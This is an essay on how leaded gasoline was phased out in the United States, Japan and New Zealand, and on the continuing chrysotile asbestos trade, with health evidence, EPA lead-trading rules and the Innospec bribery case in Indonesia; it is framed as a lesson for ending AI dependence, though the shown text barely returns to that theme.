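# The phase-outs of leaded gasoline and chrysotile asbestos, and what they imply for ending AI dependence worldwide

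## What leaded gasoline and chrysotile asbestos are

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel containing tetraethyl lead (TEL), a compound that refiners added for most of the twentieth century to stop engines from knocking. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral that manufacturers mix into cement roofing, water pipes and brake linings. Both make people ill, and governments have been trying to get rid of both for about half a century. The last filling stations to sell leaded gasoline, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a press release from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Chrysotile is still on the market. The US Geological Survey's yearly summary, *Asbestos* (Flanagan, 2026), put world consumption in 2025 at about 930,000 metric tons, less than half the 2 million tons of 2000. People who want to end dependence on AI worldwide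 can therefore study both a completed phase-out and an unfinished one.

### Engine knock and tetraethyl lead

In a gasoline engine, the piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, a spark plug lights it, and a flame normally spreads from the plug through the cylinder until the fuel is gone. Knock happens when rising heat and pressure ignite some of the fuel before the flame reaches it. This second burn makes the pressure spike, and the uneven force can damage the piston. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Gasoline explained*, knock was common before engines had computerized ignition.

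A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. Testers run the fuel in a special engine, adjust the compression until the fuel knocks at a set intensity, and compare it with blends of iso-octane, which strongly resists knock and has the value 100, and heptane, which knocks very easily and has the value 0. A fuel rated 90 resists knock as well as a blend of 90 parts iso-octane and 10 parts heptane. Carmakers care about the number because a high-octane fuel tolerates more compression, which lets an engine get more work out of each gallon.

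Tetraethyl lead (TEL) cheaply raises the octane number of gasoline. Its molecule is a lead atom with four ethyl groups attached. In the hot cylinder the molecule breaks up, and the lead interrupts the reactions that make fuel ignite spontaneously. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect on December 9, 1921. According to *Ethyl*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005), two to four grams per gallon were enough, at a cost of about a penny.

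The researchers already knew of other ways to raise octane, such as adding ethanol or aromatic hydrocarbons like benzene. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI) attributes the choice of lead to its lower production cost, while Kovarik puts more weight on profit. Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors project, calculated in 1923 that leaded fuel could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey later sold the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. According to Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, they kept the word "lead" out of the additive's name and sales literature to avoid alarming the public.

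### How lead reaches people and what it does

Lead in gasoline left the exhaust as particles, which lingered in the air and then settled on nearby surfaces (Lobet, *Finally, the end of leaded gas*, National Geographic, 2021). Needleman and Gee estimate that at the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded gasoline released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year into the air in both the United States and Europe. People breathed it in or swallowed it with dust, soil and food. Young children were the most exposed because they put their hands and toys in their mouths. They may also absorb four to five times as much of a swallowed dose as adults do (World Health Organization, *Lead poisoning* fact sheet, 2026).

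Once inside the body, lead mimics calcium. It enters cells through calcium channels and collects in the skeleton, which holds about 95 percent of the retained lead in adults and 70 percent in children (Lanphear 2024, a review article in the New England Journal of Medicine). Lead in blood has a half-life of about 30 days, but lead in bone can persist for decades. Adults who grew up around cars that burned leaded gasoline still carry some of that lead. *Cumulative lead exposure linked to increased Alzheimer’s and dementia risk*, from the University of Michigan School of Public Health, reports that dementia was associated with lead in bone but had no strong link to current lead in blood. Bone also releases some of its lead into the blood, for instance during pregnancy and menopause.

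In children, lead mainly damages the developing brain. Very high doses cause convulsions, coma and death. The lower doses that traffic produced usually caused no obvious symptoms, so researchers could find the harm only by comparing many children. Lanphear cites a pooled analysis of seven cohort studies in which a rise in blood lead from 10 to 300 micrograms per liter was associated with a loss of nine IQ points. The loss was steepest at low levels, with six of the nine points coming in the first 100 micrograms, and nobody has found a harmless level. Blood lead in the United States averaged about 150 micrograms per liter in 1976. Studies also link childhood exposure to attention disorders and delinquency.

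In adults, lead raises the risk of high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart disease. One study in the same review followed 14,000 American adults for 19 years. After the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, people at the 90th percentile of blood lead were twice as likely to die of coronary heart disease as people at the 10th.

Modelers attribute a little over 3.5 million deaths in 2023 to lead exposure, most of them from heart disease. WHO takes this figure from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research center at the University of Washington. It covers lead from all sources, including paint, water pipes and battery recycling, so it is not a count of deaths from leaded gasoline. Past gasoline use explains much of the long-term burden, however, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. The total also depends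 on the method used, and an earlier estimate, for 2019, was 5.5 million. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* answers "probably, yes", but considers the causal evidence on heart disease thinner than the evidence on children's cognition.

### Chrysotile and the other asbestos minerals

Asbestos is a commercial name for six minerals that separate into thin, strong fibers. Chrysotile is a serpentine mineral. WHO's *Elimination of asbestos-related diseases* classifies the other five (crocidolite, amosite, anthophyllite, tremolite and actinolite) as amphiboles. Only chrysotile has had significant commercial use in this century, so disputes about the asbestos trade today are in practice about chrysotile.

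Manufacturers wanted the fiber because it has great tensile strength, conducts heat poorly and resists chemical attack. It reinforces cement roofing sheets and water pipes, and it withstands the heat of friction in brake pads and clutches. It also went into floor tiles, gaskets, insulation and protective clothing. Flanagan expects demand to continue for the foreseeable future, mainly for cement pipe, roofing sheets and other construction materials in Asia.

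Asbestos is dangerous when people breathe in its fibers, which come loose when someone mines the rock, trims a roofing sheet or knocks down an old building. The fibers cause lung scarring, called asbestosis, and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovaries. They also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membranes that line the chest and abdomen. Smoking multiplies the danger to the lungs. WHO's *Asbestos* (2024) classes all six asbestos minerals as carcinogenic.

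Chrysotile is probably less dangerous than the amphiboles. Girardi, Brauer and colleagues (2026) note in *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* that scientists consider amphiboles more harmful because their fibers are longer and stay in the lungs longer. Chrysotile's defenders start from this difference when they argue for "controlled use", the claim that chrysotile is safe to use if workplace exposure is kept low. The remaining scientific uncertainty is too narrow to support that argument. It is settled that chrysotile causes cancer, but researchers at the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC) are still trying to measure precisely how much lung cancer and mesothelioma it causes, according to the agency's *About Asbestos*.

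Asbestos cancers appear decades after exposure. In high-income regions, asbestos accounted for about 80 percent of deaths from occupational cancer in 2016, and the *Chrysotile Asbestos factsheet* (2025), from the Australian government's Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency, traces this to use that peaked three to four decades ago. The agency expects deaths to keep rising for decades in some poorer countries where use has continued or grown. Because of this delay, called latency, a government that bans chrysotile has to pay for substitutes at once but will see fewer cancers only a generation later. Old roofs and pipes also keep exposing the people who repair and demolish them. With lead, part of the benefit came quickly. Average blood lead in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1976 and 1980, early in the phase-out, the planned reduction of leaded gasoline use to zero.

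Girardi and colleagues give the most recent estimate of asbestos deaths, about 230,700 worldwide in 2023. It covers cancers from exposure at work to any type of asbestos. The modelers treat asbestos as the only risk factor for mesothelioma, so they use deaths from that disease to estimate exposure. They divide a country's excess of mesothelioma deaths by the excess in a heavily exposed population, and use the ratio as a measure of the country's exposure to asbestos. They combine this ratio with the known relative risks to estimate the share of lung, laryngeal and ovarian cancers attributable to asbestos. This method underestimates exposure in countries where doctors seldom diagnose mesothelioma. The figure also leaves out asbestosis and most exposure outside work.

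Official estimates of asbestos deaths have risen as methods improved. Kazan-Allen (2025), in *Global Asbestos Mortality*, an update from a campaign against asbestos, contrasts the International Labour Organization's 2006 estimate of 100,000 deaths a year with a 2017 paper that suggested more than 300,000. The estimate for lead is still about fifteen times larger than the one for asbestos, but this doesn't mean leaded gasoline is fifteen times deadlier than chrysotile, because the lead estimate covers heart disease from every source of lead, while the asbestos estimate covers only cancers from work.

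### The first warnings

Both substances drew warnings early. Commercial asbestos mining began in 1878, and by 1898 British factory inspectors counted asbestos among the four most serious workplace dusts of the year. In 1906 French inspectors reported 16 deaths at one asbestos textile factory in its first five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). Newman Taylor, in *The Asbestos Story*, dates public awareness to 1924, when Nellie Kershaw died of scarred lungs at 33 after seven years of spinning asbestos yarn. That October, five workers who made TEL at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within about a week, several after hallucinations and violent delirium. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The manufacturers replied that TEL was safe once diluted in fuel. At a federal conference in May 1925,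 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted slow lead poisoning and hardened arteries in "vast numbers of the population" (quoted by Lanphear). The US Public Health Service nevertheless concluded in 1926 that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

### Bans, holdout states and exporting industries

Governments and newspapers use the word "ban" for at least four different measures, and a country can adopt one without the others.

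Regulators can limit how much of a substance a product may contain, or they can ban sales of the product, though often only for certain uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency began with a limit in 1973, when it ordered a gradual reduction of lead in all grades of gasoline but kept leaded gasoline legal. In 1996 it banned sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles. By then, leaded fuel made up 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EESI. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

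A country that closes its own mines or factories may still consume as much of the product as before. India banned asbestos mining more than a decade ago, yet it imported almost 2 million tons of asbestos between 2020 and 2025, more than any other country, according to *The Death Throes of the Asbestos Industry* by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat (IBAS), a campaign group.

Governments phasing out a product often don't end exports, so producers can keep supplying foreign buyers. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that the extraction, sale and use of asbestos were unconstitutional. By 2019 the country's producer was asking the court for permission to restart its mine for export only (US Geological Survey [USGS], 2020). The court upheld its ruling in 2023, but the company still reported export sales of 166,890 tons in 2024.

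Even within one country, these measures can come decades apart. The last asbestos mine in the United States closed in 2002, but imports of the raw fiber remained legal until May 2024. International rules add to the confusion. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, requires prior informed consent for the chemicals on its list, so exporters may ship them only in line with the importing country's stated decision. "Listing isn't a ban", as an advocate of listing chrysotile told Renner (2007) in *Chrysotile on Ice*.

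A holdout state is a country that keeps using, making or exporting a product after most others have stopped. The term is easy to apply to leaded gasoline, because only Algeria, Yemen and Iraq remained holdouts by 2016. It is harder to apply to chrysotile because only a little over 70 countries have banned asbestos, so the useful test is whether a country still mines or buys chrysotile in quantity, regardless of its laws. An exporting industry consists of producers that depend on foreign buyers, often after their home market has closed, as Brazil's chrysotile company does.

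AI dependence means relying on AI so heavily that withdrawing it would cause a serious loss of skill, output or services. An office that could drop its chatbot with little trouble uses AI but does not depend on it.

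## Taking lead out of gasoline in the United States, Japan and New Zealand

The phase-out of leaded gasoline began as a side effect of rules against smog. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, American carmakers had to reduce the unburned fuel, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides in exhaust. They chose catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so refiners had to start making unleaded gasoline. Japan took a similar route and moved faster. New Zealand, which did little about other exhaust pollutants until the 2000s, had the most heavily leaded gasoline in the world in 1974 and sold leaded fuel until 1996.

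### The catalytic converter

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal inside. When hot exhaust passes over the metal, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form mostly carbon dioxide and water. Lead in the exhaust coats the metal and stops these reactions. The lead deposits can also block the flow of exhaust, according to EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, a 1999 handbook for foreign officials.

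General Motors, whose researchers had discovered TEL's antiknock effect, now asked refiners to stop using it. The company had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962. On January 22, 1970, GM's president, Edward Cole, called for an end to lead additives so that carmakers could fit platinum converters, according to Environmental History's *Timeline*. Ethyl later proposed a "lead tolerant" converter, without success.

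Nobody would buy a car that needed unleaded gasoline unless filling stations sold the fuel, so in January 1973 EPA ordered that one unleaded grade be generally available by July 1, 1974, in time for the 1975 models (EPA 1973). The order exempted only small retailers. Carmakers also had to fit the new cars with fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps.

From then on, demand for leaded gasoline shrank by itself as drivers replaced cars that could burn it with cars that could not. By June 1979, nearly half of American gasoline was unleaded. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes only about 36 percent of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988 to limits on refineries, and most of the rest to the turnover of the fleet. With the limits, lead use had fallen by 1981 to a level that turnover alone would not have reached until about 1987.

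The converter also gave EPA a reason to act before doctors agreed about the harm. In 1972 the agency asked the federal health department for a medical case against leaded gasoline. The department declined, saying that no data showed a hazard to health. EPA could still require unleaded fuel, because nobody disputed that lead damaged the platinum catalyst in converters.

The mechanism worked less well than planned because some drivers used leaded gasoline where unleaded was required. Leaded regular cost about 7 cents a gallon less, and many people believed that engines ran better on it. In a 1983 survey, EPA found leaded fuel in about 15.5 percent of the vehicles that required unleaded. This "misfueling" destroyed catalytic converters and kept demand for lead high. In 1982 the agency had predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but in 1985 it raised the forecast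 to 35.7 billion (EPA (1985)).

### Limits on lead content

EPA regulated the lead in the remaining gasoline separately, to protect health. American gasoline contained 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon in 1973. That November the agency announced limits that would fall from 1.7 grams in 1975 to 0.6 grams in 1978, and put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. According to the advocacy group EDF (2011), oil company representatives testified that the reduction would make gasoline unaffordable and leave the companies without money for exploration. Ethyl sued, but in March 1976 a federal appeals court upheld EPA's authority. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that an agency that waits for certainty can often only react to harm, not prevent it.

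EPA postponed the limits several times, and the first binding ones took effect in October 1979. Large refineries then faced this schedule:

| From | Limit (grams of lead per gallon) | Gasoline included in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8, for refineries that raised unleaded output | All gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5 | All gasoline |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
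| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | Ban on road fuel with added lead or more than 0.05 | All road gasoline |

The 1982 change in the limit from 0.5 to 1.1 grams per gallon tightened the rules, because the two limits were calculated differently. Under the older limit, a refinery averaged its lead over all the gasoline it made. If half of its gasoline was unleaded, the other half could contain 1.0 gram per gallon, and if three quarters was unleaded, the last quarter could contain 2.0. EPA had chosen this method to encourage production of unleaded fuel. By 1982 unleaded fuel was well established, so the agency began to average over leaded gallons only. Total lead would then fall along with sales of leaded gasoline.

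The Reagan administration had meant to relax the limits. It put them under review in August 1981, and everyone expected cuts to the program, according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*. Many refiners who had fought regulation then changed sides. Newell and Rogers explain that several large companies had already paid for equipment that let them use less lead than the rules allowed. They would lose the advantage of that investment if EPA dropped the rules, but competitors would have to spend money too if it kept the rules and ended the exemptions for small refineries. New health evidence from the Centers for Disease Control also made relaxing the limits harder to defend. When EPA proposed the much deeper cut to 0.1 grams in August 1984, only the makers of lead additives and the small refineries still opposed it.

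### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

By the early 1980s researchers could measure how much gasoline contributed to the lead in people's blood. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), EPA's analysis of the final cut, compared fuel data with blood tests from a national health survey. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in gasoline fell by about half, and blood lead fell too. The two also moved together within each year, rising in summer, when Americans drove more, and falling in winter. The relationship held after the economists adjusted for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. Experimenters who changed the isotopes in gasoline lead, so that they could recognize it in blood, reached similar results. Gasoline supplied about half of the lead in American blood in the 1970s.

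The economists estimated the cost of a limit of 0.1 grams by running a computer model of the country's refineries at the old limit and at the new one. The difference was $608 million for 1986. They estimated the benefits for the same year at $7.8 billion.

Three quarters of that benefit, $5.9 billion, came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men. Most of it was the value of about 5,000 avoided deaths, at $1 million each. The studies behind these numbers were so new that EPA did not rely on them. The other benefits alone added up to $1.9 billion, about three times the cost. About $1.1 billion of this was savings on car maintenance and fuel, since lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs. The estimate for children was deliberately low. The economists expected the rule to keep roughly 170,000 children below the level at which doctors recommended further tests. They counted $3,500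 for each child, $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, but nothing for abilities that a child lost permanently.

EPA adopted the limit but did not ban lead entirely because it worried about valve seats, the surfaces on which an engine's valves close. In older engines, lead deposits protect them from wear. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a summary from Congress's audit office, EPA concluded that these engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams of lead per gallon, so a limit of 0.1 left a margin. The danger was probably small even without lead. The US Army ran 7,600 vehicles on unleaded fuel for three years and reported three cases of worn valve seats, according to EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985). EPA's own economists estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost another $149 million and bring at least $193 million in benefits. EPA still did not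 impose one then, and the ban on leaded road fuel took effect on January 1, 1996, under the Clean Air Act (Federal Register (1996)). Aircraft, racing cars, boats and farm machines could still use leaded fuel.

Average blood lead in the United States fell by 78 percent between 1978 and 1991. In children, it fell from roughly 80 micrograms per liter in 1986 to 9 in 2021, according to a public health researcher whom Lobet interviewed. Survey data from the late 1970s indicate that cutting lead in gasoline was the largest cause of the early decline, though restrictions on lead in paint and plumbing also contributed to the overall drop.

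### Trading and banking lead rights

A refinery that stops adding lead has to raise octane another way. It can process the fuel further, which takes expensive equipment, or buy other additives. Large refineries often had the equipment, but small ones usually did not. From November 1982, the EPA let refineries that used less lead than their limit sell the unused grams to refineries that used more.

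Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per leaded gallon, and two refineries, one large and one small, each make a million leaded gallons. Each may then use 1.1 million grams of lead. The large refinery uses only 0.9 grams per gallon and sells its spare 200,000 grams to the small one, which uses 1.3 grams per gallon. Together they use 2.2 million grams, the same as if both had met the limit. EPA Journal gave these concentrations as an example in 1985. Now suppose, with invented costs, that avoiding a gram of lead costs the large refinery half a cent and the small one 2 cents. Avoiding the 200,000 grams costs the large refinery $1,000, and would have cost the small one $4,000. At a price of 1 cent a gram, the small refinery pays $2,000 for the rights, and both companies are better off than without the trade.

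In 1985 EPA added banking, which let refineries save unused lead allowances for later. A refinery that made a million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.7 grams of lead per gallon in the spring of 1985, when the limit was still 1.1, could save 400,000 grams. In 1986, when the limit was 0.1, it could use those grams to make a million gallons with 0.5 grams per gallon. Refineries had until the end of 1987 to use their savings, and many needed the time to install equipment.

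Both schemes were popular. The share of lead that changed hands between refineries rose from about 7 percent in the third quarter of 1983 to more than 50 percent in the second quarter of 1987. Before banking began, EPA's economists expected it to save between $173 million and $226 million, or 16 to 20 percent of the cost of the new limit. Refiners then banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the 9.1 billion assumed in the higher estimate, so Newell and Rogers think the true saving was larger. They cite an estimate that trading and banking together saved hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is rough because EPA never collected full data on prices, and the economists who made the estimate had only anecdotal reports of less than a cent per gram at first and 2 to 5 cents once banking began.

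The flexibility also made cheating easier. EPA set the limit per gallon, so anyone who added gallons without adding lead earned rights. A service station that mixed 100,000 gallons of alcohol into a million gallons of gasoline at the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon could sell rights to 110,000 grams of lead. By the beginning of 1985, some 300 of these "alcohol blenders" were reporting trades to an agency that had expected reports from about 250 refineries, and the number of blenders doubled within a year. Their reports were full of mistakes. Some sellers claimed rights for gasoline that did not exist, and the false rights could be resold several times before EPA noticed. After it began audits, the agency issued 17 notices of violation in 1987 alone and proposed more than $54 million in penalties. Newell and Rogers suggest that EPA could have avoided much of this by giving each refinery a fixed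 allowance or by limiting the market to traditional refiners. Even so, they estimate that the benefits of the American phase-out were about ten times its costs.

### Japan

In April 1970 Japanese newspapers reported high levels of lead in the blood of people who lived near Ushigome Yanagicho, a busy intersection in a low-lying part of Tokyo. Later tests cast doubt on the results, but by then the public was calling for a ban. In June the trade ministry issued a notice to reduce lead gradually. Umeda (2022) found in *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline*, a post for the US Library of Congress, that the ministry already had another reason to do so. In February it and the carmakers had moved toward technology that needed unleaded fuel, because they expected stricter exhaust standards in the United States.

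The Japanese government acted on fuel and cars together. In March 1971 the cabinet cut the limit on TEL in gasoline from 1.3 to 0.3 cubic centimeters per liter. The new limit was about 1.2 grams of lead per gallon, close to what the United States set for leaded gasoline eleven years later. The government had decided in 1970 that carmakers must design every new model sold after March 1972 to work with unleaded regular, according to Laveskog's *Gasoline additives*.

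Japan originally planned to remove lead from both regular and premium gasoline on April 1, 1974 (Uchida, 1971). Refiners missed that date. In February 1975 they switched regular gasoline to unleaded but kept lead in premium to protect the valve seats of older cars (Saito, 1975, *Some Problems from Lead-free Gasoline*). This arrangement probably spared Japan much of the misfueling that troubled EPA, because American stations sold cheap leaded regular next to unleaded, while Japanese drivers who wanted lead had to buy premium. By 1981 less than 3 percent of the gasoline sold in Japan was leaded.

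Sources disagree about when Japan banned leaded gasoline completely. Lobet gives 1980. Umeda and Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* give 1986. Cosmo Oil's *Fuel Oil Quality Regulations and Responses*, a Japanese refiner's account, dates the end of all production and sales to 1987. Lobet's date is almost certainly too early, because some leaded fuel was still on sale in 1981 and, according to Cosmo Oil, unleaded premium reached the market only in 1983. Most of the lead may have been gone by 1980, however. Choosing between 1986 and 1987 is harder. Umeda cites a cabinet order for the 1971 limit but no law for 1986, so 1986 may mark the end of sales rather than a legal ban. Our World in Data adds little independent support for that year, because it compiled its table of bans from several published lists, including Wikipedia's. The safest conclusion is that Japan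 had removed nearly all lead from gasoline by 1981 and the rest by 1986 or 1987. Either year would make it the first country to finish.

The refiners' costs were considerable. Cosmo Oil puts the Japanese petroleum industry's investment in removing lead at about 300 billion yen.

### New Zealand

New Zealand's gasoline contained 0.84 grams of lead per liter in 1974, or about 3.2 grams per gallon. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) reports that this was the highest concentration of any country. That year the Clean Air Council, an official advisory body, called for a reduction. In August 1981 the Toxic Substances Board, which advised the Department of Health, resolved that refiners should stop adding lead as soon as practicable because it endangered a significant part of the population. The government did not act. When an opposition member introduced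 a bill for unleaded gasoline in 1982, members of the governing party called it "emotional bandwaggoning" and praised how clean the country's air was.

New Zealand's newly elected Labour government changed policy in August 1984 and promised unleaded gasoline from 1986. Unleaded fuel replaced leaded regular in 1987, but premium remained leaded. The last legal sales of leaded gasoline were on September 30, 1996. Wilson and Horrocks searched government archives and published research to find out why the process took more than two decades.

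Their best-documented explanation is lobbying by Associated Octel, the British company that supplied the additive and later, under the name Innospec, admitted to bribing officials abroad. The oil companies that owned most of New Zealand's only refinery were also major shareholders in Octel, but they left the public argument to it. Octel's chief medical officer, David Gething, met ministers and officials in 1983, then wrote to a senior official at the Ministry of Energy to ask about the mood in another department. He also advised the Department of Health to keep air monitors away from busy road junctions, because high readings there caused "unnecessary alarm". Two years earlier, an Australian chemist who came to speak about lead in children found that members of Parliament and health officials already had a detailed critique of his research. In the 1990s Octel ran newspaper advertisements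 saying that unleaded premium could cause cancer and comparing it with asbestos and cigarettes. The claim was based on benzene, which refiners' substitutes for lead were likely to increase in the exhaust. Octel didn't mention that leaded gasoline contained suspected carcinogens too, which refiners added to keep lead from building up in engines.

Officials also kept asking for local proof. In 1983 the Ministry of Energy advised the government not to act until a national survey of blood lead showed a need, although the United States had been restricting lead for years. Octel supported a survey. Studies of New Zealand children later linked lead to behavior problems and poor school performance, but Wilson and Horrocks found little sign that these results influenced policy.

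The agencies were badly equipped to judge the evidence. The Department of Health had no specialist in environmental epidemiology, and energy officials depended on the refinery's computer to work out what removing lead would cost. In 1980 the health minister told Parliament that children living beside an Auckland motorway had no more lead in their blood than children in three other places. But the researchers had found significantly less in children from one of those places, a new estate on former farmland. The other two groups lived among old houses with lead paint and near a battery factory. At least eight ministries and advisory bodies were involved, and by 1990 reporters struggled to find out which was in charge.

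Decisions at the refinery then made the delay harder to end. When the company expanded the plant in the early 1980s, it had diesel and other products to consider, and it chose a hydrocracker over a catalytic cracker. This reduced its capacity to make unleaded gasoline. In the 1990s, the company needed new equipment to make unleaded premium, and managers complained that the government would not tell them what it wanted.

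### How well the New Zealand case supports its explanations

The letters that Wilson and Horrocks quote, some of them obtained under the country's freedom of information law, leave little doubt that Octel had close access to officials. The letters are weaker evidence that this access caused the delay. In October 1994 the energy minister wavered over the final phase-out and mentioned benzene, and Wilson and Horrocks suggest that Octel's campaign may have had an effect. But the advertisement they cite is from 1995, so any influence in 1994 must have come from something earlier, such as the visits and letters of Octel's consultants. Horrocks, who did most of the archival work, had done paid work against leaded gasoline for Friends of the Earth between 1979 and 1988. Wilson and Horrocks disclose this, call their three main causes "likely", and ask for interviews and comparisons with other countries.

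A comparison with the United States weakens the argument from lobbying. American additive makers sued EPA and oil companies predicted ruin, yet lead use fell steeply. The United States and New Zealand banned leaded gasoline in the same year, as did Germany, and the European Union followed only in 2000. But New Zealand didn't begin its reductions until 1986, when the American limit was already down to 0.1 grams per gallon. For children living beside main roads, that delay mattered more than the date of the final ban.

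Wilson and Horrocks mention a simpler explanation for the late start but do not include it among their main causes. New Zealand did not move decisively to control other exhaust pollutants until 2003 to 2006, so carmakers had no legal reason to fit converters for its market. Nor did it require new cars to run on unleaded fuel in 1986, a step Japan had taken for 1972. Opponents of lead therefore had to win on health alone, where Octel could dispute every study and officials could ask for another. The arguments that finally proved decisive were about engines and cost. A 1988 analysis for the Ministry for the Environment showed that keeping leaded gasoline would mean missing out on newer engines and burning more fuel. Nobody in government had ever estimated the health costs of lead.

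## How the last maker of the lead additive bribed officials

Associated Octel, whose consultants had lobbied officials in New Zealand, paid officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying TEL. The company became Innospec in 2006 and pleaded guilty in London and Washington in March 2010. The prosecutions made many of its emails, invoices and sales figures public, so readers can roughly estimate how much a year's delay in the phase-out was worth to the company and how much it paid for that delay.

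### A monopoly in a shrinking market

Innospec made TEL in Britain and sold part of it through a Swiss subsidiary. According to Lord Justice Fulford's 2014 English Court of Appeal judgment in *Serious Fraud Office v Papachristos & Anor*, the company's main customers from about 2000 were Iran, South Africa, Venezuela and Indonesia, and by 2001 it was the only major manufacturer left. TEL was a "sunset industry", but it still brought in most of the company's income.

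The last seller in a shrinking market can do well, because it can keep its price up while its volume falls. Nobody builds a new plant for a product that governments are phasing out, because the plant would close before it paid for itself. As existing producers leave, their customers go to whoever remains. Those customers cannot easily refuse a high price until they have another way to raise octane.

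Innospec's prices fit this pattern. In November 2006 an executive wrote in an internal email that the company had supplied Indonesia with 28,390 tons of TEL since January 2000 for $277 million, an average of about $9,800 a ton (quoted in Peeples, *Corrupt Executives Sent To Prison For Pumping Toxic Leaded Fuel Overseas*, 2014). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had jurisdiction because Innospec's parent company was listed in New York. According to its complaint (SEC, 2010), Indonesia's state oil company, Pertamina, paid about $10,700 a ton in January 2005, and Iraq paid about $13,900 under a contract signed in October 2004. Innospec's profit was 44% of revenue on the Indonesian sales that the SEC linked to bribes and 50% on Iraqi sales before 2004, but only 18% on the 2004 Iraqi contract.

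If Indonesia bought most of its $277 million of TEL over six years, it spent about $46 million a year. At a profit of 44 percent, Innospec earned about $20 million a year from these sales. The SEC traced about $2.9 million in bribes to Indonesian officials between 2000 and 2005. By this rough estimate, the company would have recovered the bribes if they had delayed unleaded gasoline by two months.

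Innospec had some competition. A rival agent in Indonesia was marketing TEL from China, and refiners could also buy MMT, a manganese-based octane additive. Innospec had its own lead-free additive, an iron compound called PLUTOcen, which it tested in Indonesia but never sold there. PLUTOcen raised octane less than TEL did. Prosecutors argued that the company promoted such alternatives only enough to avoid being "left behind" when TEL sales ended.

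### The payments in Indonesia

From 1982 Innospec sold TEL in Indonesia through an agent, PT Soegih Interjaya, whose principal was Willy Sebastian Lim. The company typically paid the agent a commission of 5 to 8 percent, and the agent passed some of the money to officials. Innospec's staff called the scheme "the Indonesian Way", "TEL optimization" or "the Lead Defense Fund", according to a second complaint, against the head of the TEL business and the company's agent in Iraq (SEC, 2010).

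Prosecutors said one of the recipients was Indonesia's director general of oil and gas. According to ICCT (2021), a transport research group, his directorate had ordered in 1999 that the country's gasoline meet a standard requiring unleaded fuel by 2003. Innospec agreed to pay him $40 a ton if a year's orders of the additive exceeded 4,000 tons and $50 a ton if they exceeded 5,000. The SEC said the company owed him $261,055 for 2000 and $294,970 for 2001. At $50 a ton, those sums would correspond to orders of about 5,200 tons in the first year and 5,900 in the second. He therefore stood to earn more if Indonesia bought more of the additive, even though his office was supposed to remove lead from the country's gasoline.

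The agent billed Innospec for these payments as travel and promotion, and the company recorded one of them in its books as legal fees. *The Pertamina Bribery Case* (Movanet, 2010) reproduces parts of the British prosecution document, which identifies the director general by name and office. He left the post in August 2002 to run a new oil and gas authority. The SEC believed the payments to him continued until about 2005 and totaled $1.3 million. He denied the allegation when The Jakarta Post (2010) reported it.

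Innospec also paid people at Pertamina. It wired $700,000 to a Swiss bank account in 2000 and 2001 in exchange for all of Pertamina's TEL business until 2003. It paid for a Mercedes for an official who signed purchase orders, and a superior later told him to stop driving it to the office because of the impression it gave. For an order of 446 tons in January 2005, the company gave its agent $300,000 to pass on to another official, and paid for that official and his family to travel to Britain. British prosecutors described some payments that were not tied to any order as "general sweeteners".

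An email from May 2004 is the clearest evidence of an attempt to stop the phase-out itself. In it, an employee of the agent told Innospec that his boss had been working hard to keep Indonesian officials from switching to unleaded fuel in January 2005. He added that his boss "might need some extra money to support the Lead Defense activities".

### What the sales figures cover

Accounts of the case give very different sums, mostly because they cover different periods. Fulford gives just over $170 million for TEL sales to Indonesia and just over $11.7 million for the agent's commissions. The Jakarta Post (2010) explains that both figures cover only the period of the charge against the company, February 14, 2002 to December 31, 2006. An unknown part of the commissions went on bribes and the rest paid for ordinary sales work, so $11.7 million is not an estimate of the bribes.

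The $277 million in the internal email counts sales from January 2000, two years earlier than the other sales figure, and is $107 million larger. The payments to the director general imply orders of 11,100 tons in 2000 and 2001, which would have cost about $108 million at the average price. The two figures therefore appear to describe the same trade. The SEC's figure of $48.6 million is smaller because it counts only sales that the agency tied to particular bribes.

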